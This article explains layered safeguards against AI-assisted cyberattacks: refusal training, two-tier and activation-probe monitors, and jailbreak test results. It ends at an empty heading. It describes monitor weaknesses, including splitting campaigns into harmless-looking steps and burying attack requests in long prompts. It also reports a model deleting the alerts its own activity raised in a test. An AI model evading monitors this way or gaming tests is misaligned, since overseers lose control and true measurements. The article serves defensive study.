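# Layered safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks: safety training, monitoring and enforcement

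## What is a cyber safety stack, and what is it meant to stop?

A cyber safety stack is the set of safeguards an AI developer places in and around a model so that several of them must fail before the model helps anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. Developers started building these stacks when their models became good at ordinary computer security work: reading code, finding the mistakes that let an outsider in (vulnerabilities) and writing programs that take advantage of them (exploits). Both defenders and attackers of computer systems want this help, and they often ask for it in the same words.

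### The dual-use problem

Suppose someone pastes a few hundred lines of a web server's code into a chat window and writes, "Find the security flaws in this program and tell me which is the most serious." They may maintain the server and want to fix it, or they may be a consultant hired by the owner to look for weak points. They may also have copied the code from a public archive because a company they plan to rob runs the same software. The correct answer is the same list of flaws in each case. The request doesn't show which of the three sent it, and asking for a reason helps little because an attacker can claim to be the consultant.

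Security specialists call knowledge or help "dual use" when it serves both attack and defence, and much of their own work is dual use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reported that model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, lists penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's consent), vulnerability research, large-scale scanning and malware analysis as defensive jobs whose techniques can also do harm. Often the only difference is whether the attacker or the defender acts first. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading AI companies, writes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a model that can spot a vulnerability for an attacker can also help a defender patch it before the attacker arrives.

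A developer could refuse every request of this kind, but that would deny help to the maintainer as well as the thief. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that no system can guarantee that it prevents all misuse without badly hurting defensive work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues that defenders currently have a "defender's window", a short and perhaps temporary period in which AI favours them. If that is right, over-refusal also weakens security, because it leaves open flaws that someone could have fixed.

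### Defence in depth

The stack is meant to handle this uncertainty by spreading the judgement over several safeguards. This approach, called defence in depth, combines different safeguards because each one will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review advised by a panel from 30 countries, illustrates it with a "Swiss cheese diagram", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes. A dangerous request that gets through a hole in one slice will probably be stopped by the next, and harm follows only where the holes line up.

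Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, a technique that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. No developer would want to rely on such a fallible safeguard alone. But layering safeguards can look somewhat more protective than it is, because each new one helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the others miss, and developers need to test whether it does.

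A later layer can be useful even when it fails to block anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that when one layer fails, others may prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff in time to intervene. An alert raised after an attack has begun is still useful if the attack takes long enough for staff to interrupt it.

Against users who want help with an attack, the stack has four main layers:

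- **Safety training** teaches the model itself which requests to answer, which to answer in part and which to refuse.
- **Monitoring** puts separate automated systems over the traffic, where they check prompts, tool calls and outputs for dangerous use.
- **Account enforcement** adds up what an account does over time and leads to warnings, restrictions, suspensions or bans.
- **Trusted access** loosens the restrictions for users who have proved their identity and their legitimate purpose.

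These four safeguards do more than repeat one another because they can draw on different evidence. The model works from the conversation. A monitor can apply a stricter or more specialised test to the same material. Enforcement staff have weeks of an account's history, which may show a pattern that no single conversation contains. An identity check adds facts from outside the computer, such as whether the person asking about the web server works for the firm that runs it. These facts bear most directly on the dual-use problem, but most users never supply them.

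### From a statement of intent to GPT-5.3-Codex

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though every new model could reach the level of cyber ability that its rules call "High", and that it would manage the risk through "a layered safety stack". Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it chose layers because cybersecurity touches almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone. The safeguards aimed at users sat on top of protections for OpenAI's own infrastructure, including controls on what data can leave its systems. OpenAI had promised trusted access but had not yet introduced it.

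OpenAI put the plan into practice two months later, on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code over long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and restricted the riskiest uses to a programme for vetted security professionals.

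OpenAI treated the model as "high" for cybersecurity as a precaution. According to the system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim on X, writing that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Goldman quotes him.

That conclusion came from three tests. OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It chose a test and a pass mark for each skill. Earlier models had always failed at least one test, which gave the company grounds for a lower rating, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

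GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications without a description of the flaw, it scored 90% against 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs in 102, which is weak evidence that the newer model is more consistent. GPT-5.3-Codex showed a clear improvement on the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole operation. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, while GPT-5.2-Codex had completed eight. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it found an unintended gap in the test set-up and deleted the alerts its own activity had raised. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model failed that scenario.

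The 80% needs to be read with care. A scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The imitation networks had no defenders to notice and remove an intruder, and they lacked the clutter that builds up in a network over years of use. OpenAI describes good results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack exercises. OpenAI therefore no longer had grounds to rule out the "High" level, but the tests hadn't shown that the model had reached it.

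### What "High" and "Critical" mean

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, each of which requires the company to add safeguards.

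A model reaches **High** if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection) or both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI's concern is that existing kinds of attack would become faster and more numerous. Before release, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse, and it must protect the model from theft. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

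**Critical** capability poses a new kind of threat, and a model has it if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools to find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, with no human stepping in. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.) The second is to invent a novel attack strategy and carry it out against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Critical capability requires safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans a release, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

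These definitions leave room for judgement, and OpenAI has not always worded them the same way. Its December 2025 statement described "High" as the ability either to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to meaningfully assist with stealthy, complex intrusions. This is a higher bar than the Framework's for exploits but a lower one for operations, because it requires only assistance where the Framework requires automation.

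GPT-5.3-Codex's successors stayed at High until the summer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. This time the claim rested on demonstrated ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts had the model attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the chain to the official release. Irregular's results were strong but less conclusive. Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none, but Irregular saw no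 successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the stack, then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September. It has since given the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, available only to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the Framework.

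Other developers set similar but not identical thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds as of January 2026 and found that most concern a model that enables people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, or one that carries out an entire attack by itself. Anthropic's threshold covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model's help with high-impact attacks would add harm on a severe scale. These definitions rely heavily on words such as "significantly", and the Forum acknowledges that companies have no agreed measure for them.

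### Why OpenAI judges risk by campaigns

A company needs a threat model as well as a threshold for when to worry. The threat model describes who might do the damage and by what steps, so the company can decide what its safeguards should stop. OpenAI's threat model starts from the observation that the worst cyberattacks are long projects. The attackers combine several skills, often build their own tools and infrastructure, and adapt when something goes wrong. Their aim may be espionage, coercion, or disruption on a national scale. OpenAI contrasts these operations with what it calls conventional cyber abuse, which is episodic and needs little skill. This includes phishing messages, basic malware, password theft, and ransomware that hits whoever is exposed.

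The distinction is about priority. OpenAI's usage policies still forbid malicious cyber activity of any size, and the stack will incidentally catch some petty theft. But criminals don't need a frontier model to send a phishing message, so the company mainly looks for ways a model could remove a shortage of skilled people, time or money that now limits a large operation. Meta, by contrast, includes widespread economic damage from scaled-up fraud and scams among its cyber thresholds, so what counts as "severe" is partly a company's choice.

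OpenAI concluded from this that it should assess risk by operation or campaign rather than by individual action, and it kept that approach for Astra. If an attack takes hundreds of requests over several weeks, one bad answer that gets past the safeguards isn't necessarily a disaster, and each further request gives the monitors another chance to detect the attack.

A campaign can do great harm even if each answer the attacker receives is acceptable on its own. An intruder might ask on Monday how a company's type of network is usually laid out, on Wednesday for a script that lists the machines on it, and a week later for help reading an unfamiliar log file. System administrators also make all of these requests. In February OpenAI listed this "mosaic decomposition" among the remaining risks and described it as under-studied. In September it noted that users can combine permissible steps across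 sessions, accounts, products and tools, so even a complete record of one account may show only part of the campaign.

For Astra, the company analyzed three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The February stack concentrated on misuse by people, but for Astra the company added a pathway in which the model takes harmful action without authorization, even without a malicious user.

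### Three kinds of request

Risk may be best judged across a whole campaign, but a model still has to respond to one request at a time. OpenAI therefore sorts requests and behaviour into categories, which it uses to train the model, instruct the monitors and select accounts for review. The table lists the three most important categories, with illustrative examples and how GPT-5.3-Codex handled each category at launch.

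| Category | What it covers | Mild example | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or evidently legitimate security help that someone could still misuse | "Explain why my login form is unsafe and fix it" | The model answers in full |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by AI agents, large-scale scanning or offensive tools for hardened systems, without theft or damage | An engineer has an agent hunt for unknown flaws in her own company's hardened mail server | The model helps but leaves out the riskiest part; monitors may block the exchange or pass it to a weaker model; frequent users must verify their identity |
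| Harmful action | Help with unauthorized or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as data theft or working malware | "Copy the customer list from my competitor's server" | The model refuses or steers away; monitors block; repeated attempts can cost the user access |

The low and high grades of dual use differ mainly in how advanced the help is. High-risk dual use differs from harmful action in the act and its target. The engineer's agent and an attacker's agent may run the same search on the same make of mail server, but the attacker's search is a harmful action because the server belongs to someone else. The text of a request tends to omit who owns the target and whether they gave permission, so the taxonomy helps organize the dual-use problem but doesn't solve it. OpenAI admits that experts can disagree about how to label borderline cases.

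OpenAI's account of the middle category is not quite consistent either. In one place the company writes that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests and that logged-in users have the advanced capabilities by default. In another, it writes that the model withholds high-risk information and that monitors block it. Most likely, treatment varied with the product, the user's standing and how often they asked. By September OpenAI had made some of this variation explicit. It has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

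### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Any safeguard that sorts requests will miss some dangerous ones and stop some harmless ones. Three measures describe how often these mistakes happen. A hypothetical monitor that checks 10,000 sessions, 100 of them dangerous, shows how the measures differ.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
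| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

**Recall** is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100 (90%). **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 90 of 288 (about 31%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 198 of 9,900 (2%).

People easily confuse the last two. More than two thirds of the monitor's alarms here are false, even though it wrongly stops only one harmless session in fifty, because harmless sessions greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Precision falls further when dangerous sessions are rarer. If only ten of the 10,000 sessions were dangerous, the same monitor would flag nine of them along with about 200 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 4%. For the same reason, precision can be much higher on a test set full of dangerous examples than on real traffic.

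A developer can usually raise a monitor's recall by setting it to flag more activity, but this also produces more false alarms. OpenAI chose high recall for GPT-5.3-Codex and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes obstruct low-risk work. Much of that burden falls on defenders, whose legitimate work looks most like an attack. False alarms also weaken security because they give software and human reviewers more to sort through. OpenAI warns that this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

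## What does safety training teach the model to refuse, and how reliably?

Safety training changes the model so that it declines some requests without the help of an outside system. A language model that has only learned to predict text and code does not reliably refuse requests, so its developer has to train it to do so, starting from a written policy.

### How a policy becomes behaviour

OpenAI publishes an outline of how it trains models to handle cyber requests but withholds some details because attackers could use them. Readers can fill in the missing details from how developers generally do this kind of training.

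Safety training starts with a policy on what the model should refuse. The policy is based on the three categories of request, but its writers also have to decide many particular cases. When OpenAI prepared GPT-5.5, it asked an advisory group, the Cyber Frontier Risk Council, where its safeguards might get in the way of defenders. The advisers recommended that much authorized vulnerability research stay open to everyone, provided that it concerns the user's own systems, open-source code or a laboratory set-up, and produces something a defender needs, such as a way to reproduce a crash or check a patch.

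Next, staff collect example requests and sort them by category. "How does a network scan work?" is low-risk dual use. "Scan these ten thousand addresses for an outdated mail server" is high-risk dual use because of its scale. "Now break into the ones you found and copy the mail" is a harmful action. The sorting limits what training can achieve, because a model can't learn finer distinctions than its examples contain.

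The model then writes answers to these requests, often several to each, and a grader, usually another model given the policy, scores them. The grader rewards a clear explanation of how scans work and a refusal to help with the break-in. It has to penalize needless refusals as well as dangerous help, because otherwise the model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters after each round, so that higher-scoring answers become a little more likely. It repeats this over a great many requests. OpenAI also trains its models to reason in writing before they answer, which it says helps them apply specific policies. But training still gives the model only a tendency, which carries over to requests that resemble its training examples and can fail on a request unlike any of them.

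OpenAI used reinforcement to address a related problem in its coding agents, which sometimes destroyed changes that a user made while the agent was working. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had a simulated user make conflicting edits during tasks and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Cyber training for agents needs similar practice, because an agent can accept a job that looks harmless and reach the dangerous step hours later, when no user is prompting it. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added practice environments built from records of real cyber work, which teach the model to be safe in its actions as well as its answers.

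The last step is to test the model on requests that were not in its training data. If the test reused training requests, a high score could mean only that the model had memorized the right responses.

### Safe completion

A flat refusal gives the user nothing. That is appropriate for a request to steal a competitor's customer list, but it's a poor fit for the middle category, because most of the answer may be harmless and most of the people asking may be defenders.

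With safe completion, the model can also answer a request in part. For high-risk dual-use requests, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to give the most helpful answer it could while leaving out the part it judged too risky. Suppose a hospital's network manager wants to convince her director that the hospital's remote-access server needs an urgent update, and asks for a working exploit against it. The model would not write the exploit, but it could explain what the flaw would let an intruder do, how to tell whether the server is affected, how to fix it, and what traces an earlier break-in would have left.

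Under flat refusal, the model has to decide whether to trust the person. Safe completion lets it estimate how much harm each part of the answer could do, which is easier to judge from the text of a request. A misjudgement also does less damage, because a genuine manager still gets most of what she needs and an intruder posing as one has to find the exploit elsewhere.

The method is harder to grade than refusal, though, because the grader must decide whether a partial answer already reveals the dangerous part. What counts as dangerous also depends on the reader, since a hint that is useless to a beginner may be enough for a specialist. And some defenders need the part that was withheld, because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw matters.

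### Testing whether the model follows the policy

OpenAI measured GPT-5.3-Codex by its policy compliance rate, the share of test cases in which the model followed the policy. The company built the test sets from records of actual use, which show how people phrase their requests but contain few serious attacks, and from synthetic cases that fill that gap. Some of the synthetic cases draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used, and they include defensive tasks as well as attacks. The sets cover single questions, longer conversations and sessions in which the model works as an agent.

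OpenAI favoured test cases that an automated classifier had flagged. It also grouped similar prompts together, which helps testers find ambiguous examples and avoid filling a test with near-copies of one request. This makes the test more informative about the boundary between allowed and forbidden help, but because the cases were not chosen at random, the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often the model errs in ordinary use. OpenAI gives the same warning about the test sets it used for GPT-5.5.

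GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex and the older GPT-5.1-Thinking. It followed the policy slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose model, but OpenAI found it more helpful on legitimate cyber work.

Whether the gain in helpfulness justified the extra violations depends on what kinds of violations they were, and a single compliance rate doesn't distinguish between them. The harm is probably small if the model explained a little too much about a difficult but common defensive technique, but no gain in helpfulness would make up for writing working malware more often.

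With GPT-5.5, OpenAI worked on reducing needless refusals and excessive warnings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the newer model handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers all kinds of sensitive requests, so it doesn't establish that the trade-off between preventing harm and answering harmless requests has eased in cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests look most alike.

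### What changed by September 2026

The compliance tests mostly involve ordinary requests. A determined attacker instead writes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI tests for this by giving the model a fixed set of adversarial prompts, without the monitors that accompany it in deployment. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model released two months earlier, refused 59%.

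The table compares these results with the company's cyber safety scores without a jailbreak. A score of 1 means the model's behaviour was safe and allowed throughout. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models related to Astra that OpenAI added on 22 September.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
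| Chats drawn from real use | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Synthetic agent tasks | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Agent tasks modelled on real sessions | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.983 on real chats but failed on about two in five of the jailbreak prompts, so good behaviour under ordinary questioning is weak evidence of good behaviour under attack. The reverse also holds, since Astra resists jailbreaks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored slightly lower on real chats, although that small difference may be partly chance.

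The increase in jailbreak resistance from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is too large to be explained by chance. The 95% confidence interval is 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. The rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This pattern matches OpenAI's account that it mainly strengthened the systems around the model for GPT-5.6 and invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra.

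The company did so largely by using attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to find prompts that get past a model's refusals, and then training the model on those prompts. Cybersecurity is still the weakest of the five jailbreak categories for Astra, which refused 97.3% and 98.2% of the prompts in the two biological ones. One likely reason is that so much of the permitted help in cybersecurity resembles the forbidden kind, which makes a forbidden request easier to disguise.

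### What a refusal rate leaves out

It is tempting to read 91.5% as the chance that Astra will turn an attacker away. The number is much narrower than that.

How reliably a model appears to refuse depends partly on which model the test attacks were designed to beat. OpenAI had its attacker models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that low scores for those models are therefore expected. This choice accounts for some of Astra's lead, because prompts chosen for beating one model usually beat other models less often. Attacks designed around Astra's own weaknesses would be a harder test.

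Astra may also have learned to recognize the style of the attackers it trained against. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it would still have refused about 83% of those prompts. The improvement therefore carries over to at least one unfamiliar attacker, but that attacker was also a program, and skilled people may find approaches that programs miss.

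The number of attempts also matters, because the fixed test measures the share of prompts on which the model fails, while an attacker needs only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have roughly even odds of getting through within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the average failure rate doesn't show whether a few weak spots account for most of the failures. If they do, an attacker who knows them could succeed at once, while one who doesn't could try for a long time.

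OpenAI's second test more closely resembles a persistent attack. An automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its replies, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5, and called the results "directional rather than definitive". They are hard to interpret partly because, over many attempts, a single grading error can make it look as if the model failed. Astra did better than its predecessors against attackers quite different from those it had trained with, and OpenAI considers this promising evidence that the training generalizes.

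A refusal rate doesn't measure how much help successful attacks obtained. The fixed test counts whether the model refused to give unsafe help, so a vague paragraph about a type of flaw can count as a failure just as a complete exploit does. Jailbreaks can also make a model's work worse, so an attacker may get past the refusal and receive a program that doesn't run. Later red-team campaigns checked more directly whether a jailbroken model could still produce working exploits.

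A high refusal rate may also mean that a model refuses too much. Luna refused a larger share of the cyber jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol, although Sol is the more capable model. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Comparing refusal rates therefore also requires checking how often the same models refuse legitimate requests from defenders.

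None of these tests estimates how often unsafe answers occur in practice. OpenAI estimates this by having a new model regenerate the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counting how many of the new replies break a policy. For harassment, it estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the policy. A similar estimate for cyber requests would describe everyday use much better than a jailbreak test can, but it would reveal little about the few users who are actively trying to break the model.

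Refusal rates from different developers shouldn't be ranked together. OpenAI warns against comparing even its own scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test cases change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have different policies, so one company may count an answer as correct when another would count it as a violation. A fair comparison would require testing each model with the same requests, grading rules and number of attempts. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would provide part of this.

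### Why training cannot carry the load alone

Better training could reduce most of the failures described so far. It can't supply facts that are missing from the conversation.

OpenAI's rules forbid dual-use cyber work done without the owner's permission or beyond what the owner allowed, even when the user presents it as testing or research. The model can't verify that permission, even if a consultant pastes in a signed letter from her client, because it can't contact the client. Training can make the model more or less likely to accept such letters, but either change affects honest consultants and forgers alike. Safe completion allows a partial answer instead of full help or refusal, but both still receive the same partial answer.

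OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for higher-risk accounts. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use help it would normally give. Its refusals therefore depend on how well OpenAI judges accounts using information from outside the conversation. An attacker with a new account and no history would presumably face the standard boundary.

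The company also leaves part of the middle category to its monitors. For users without trusted access, the monitors block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the building of chained exploits, even where the model itself would not refuse. The company can adjust the monitors for a verified defender without retraining the model.

OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

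An attacker may not need a jailbreak. If someone splits a campaign into steps that each count as low-risk dual use, a model that follows its policy perfectly will help with every step, because it has been trained to answer such requests in full. A policy strict enough to make the model refuse these requests would also make it refuse system administrators who ask for the same help.

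## How do monitors detect dangerous use while the model is working?

A monitor processes the same conversation as the model, but it only has to determine whether an exchange is dangerous, while the model has to be both helpful and careful.

Monitoring is difficult because developers have to check a vast number of exchanges, nearly all harmless, quickly enough that users hardly notice. A monitor that can follow a subtle conversation about security is usually a large language model itself. If it is about as capable as the model it watches, running it on every exchange could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore check all traffic with a method that needs little compute, and use the language model monitor only on the small part that looks suspicious.

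### One exchange, two tiers

GPT-5.3-Codex launched with a two-tier monitor, which OpenAI modelled on the biological safeguards of an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. The first tier is a topical classifier, a small, fast model that determines only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If an engineer asks GPT-5.3-Codex to fix the layout of a web page, the check ends there because the request is unrelated to cybersecurity.

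Next she has the model search for unknown flaws in her company's hardened mail server. The topical classifier detects the subject and passes the exchange to the second tier, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This slower language model reasons about the content before deciding which category of OpenAI's taxonomy it falls into, if any. It works much like gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI has released for sorting content according to a written policy. The right category here is high-risk dual use, because an agent is doing the vulnerability research.

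The topical classifier can be a small model because it only has to recognize whether a question is about cybersecurity, not whether an attacker or a teacher is asking. It therefore sends almost everything a security professional types to the reasoner, so the reasoner's mistakes affect her much more often than a programmer who builds shopping sites, whose work rarely reaches it.

The monitor covers tool calls and outputs as well as prompts, because an opening request may reveal very little. An agent asked to "check whether this server is secure" could read a settings file or break in, and only its later commands show which.

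### What can happen to a flagged exchange

If the reasoner finds nothing of concern, or only low-risk dual use, the exchange continues without the engineer knowing it was checked. If it finds high-risk dual use or a harmful action, the system can stop the prompt before the model answers or withhold the answer.

The system can also send the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, explains that high-risk traffic meant for GPT-5.3-Codex went to GPT-5.2 instead. This makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the newer model has. GPT-5.2 can still review the engineer's code or explain her server's settings, so if the system flags her by mistake, she just gets a somewhat worse answer. An attacker also gets an answer, but without the newer model's additional skill.

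A user who doesn't know she has been rerouted to a weaker model might think her problem is unusually hard. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice, though developers could see the name of the answering model in their request logs. OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. The early safety checks applied mostly to whole accounts, and affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, so that a mistake would affect only the exchange that caused it.

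OpenAI made its safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6. It estimates that they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity for GPT-5.6 Sol as for earlier models. Potentially harmful activity includes dual-use work that may be legitimate, so the estimate doesn't measure how many more attacks the safeguards stop. Because of the stricter safeguards, OpenAI gave ChatGPT and Codex users the option of retrying a prompt on a lower-capability model.

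The monitor's verdicts also feed the account histories and investigations that OpenAI uses to decide on warnings and bans.

### Reading the model's activations

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which its layers then revise in turn to predict what comes next. These numbers are called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, is a small program trained to recognize patterns in the activations that tend to accompany dangerous content.

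To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, developers collect texts labelled as dangerous or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. A training program then finds a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for dangerous text and low for harmless text. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the lists of activations for a text of *n* tokens, and *w* is the list of weights, the probe's score is

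score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

where *w*·*x* means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results". The monitor flags the text if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Probes need little extra compute because they only add a weighted sum of activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the extra compute for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

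OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models of that family. The classifiers read the model's activations while it writes its answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system ends the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. OpenAI can make the classifiers very sensitive because most false alarms will only cause the user a short wait.

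OpenAI also uses activations in the first tier of the older monitor. For Sol and Terra, content goes to the reasoner if either the activation-based topical classifier or the older topical classifier flags it. This should raise recall, since the first tier now misses a dangerous exchange only if both classifiers miss it, but it also sends more content to the reasoner.

Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, launched without them.

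### Google's trouble with long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Long prompts were one of their main problems, because people often give a coding model an entire codebase along with their question. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and some had a short request for an attack hidden in them.

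A linear probe that averages over the whole text missed 99% of these requests, because a few dozen suspicious tokens hardly change an average over 900,000. A probe can instead use only the highest-scoring tokens, so that harmless ones don't dilute the score. But in a text that long, a few tokens are likely to score high by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

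The researchers chose a compromise for their further experiments, a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. Averaging makes a single odd token less likely to trigger the probe, but a short dangerous passage still can. Training a probe directly on long prompts took 22 times as many resources for a similar result.

The table compares the simple averaging probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as a monitor with written instructions. Lower numbers are better throughout.

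| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attack prompts missed** | | | |
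| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| New disguises written by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe performs nearly as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It also raises fewer false alarms about harmless security questions. Flash is much better at detecting conversations that gradually turn malicious and requests disguised in new ways, although it still misses one in five of the disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

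The researchers also combined the two monitors in a system that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between to Flash. When it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, the system made fewer errors than either monitor alone. The researchers also report that such a combination can make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

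### Anthropic's combined score

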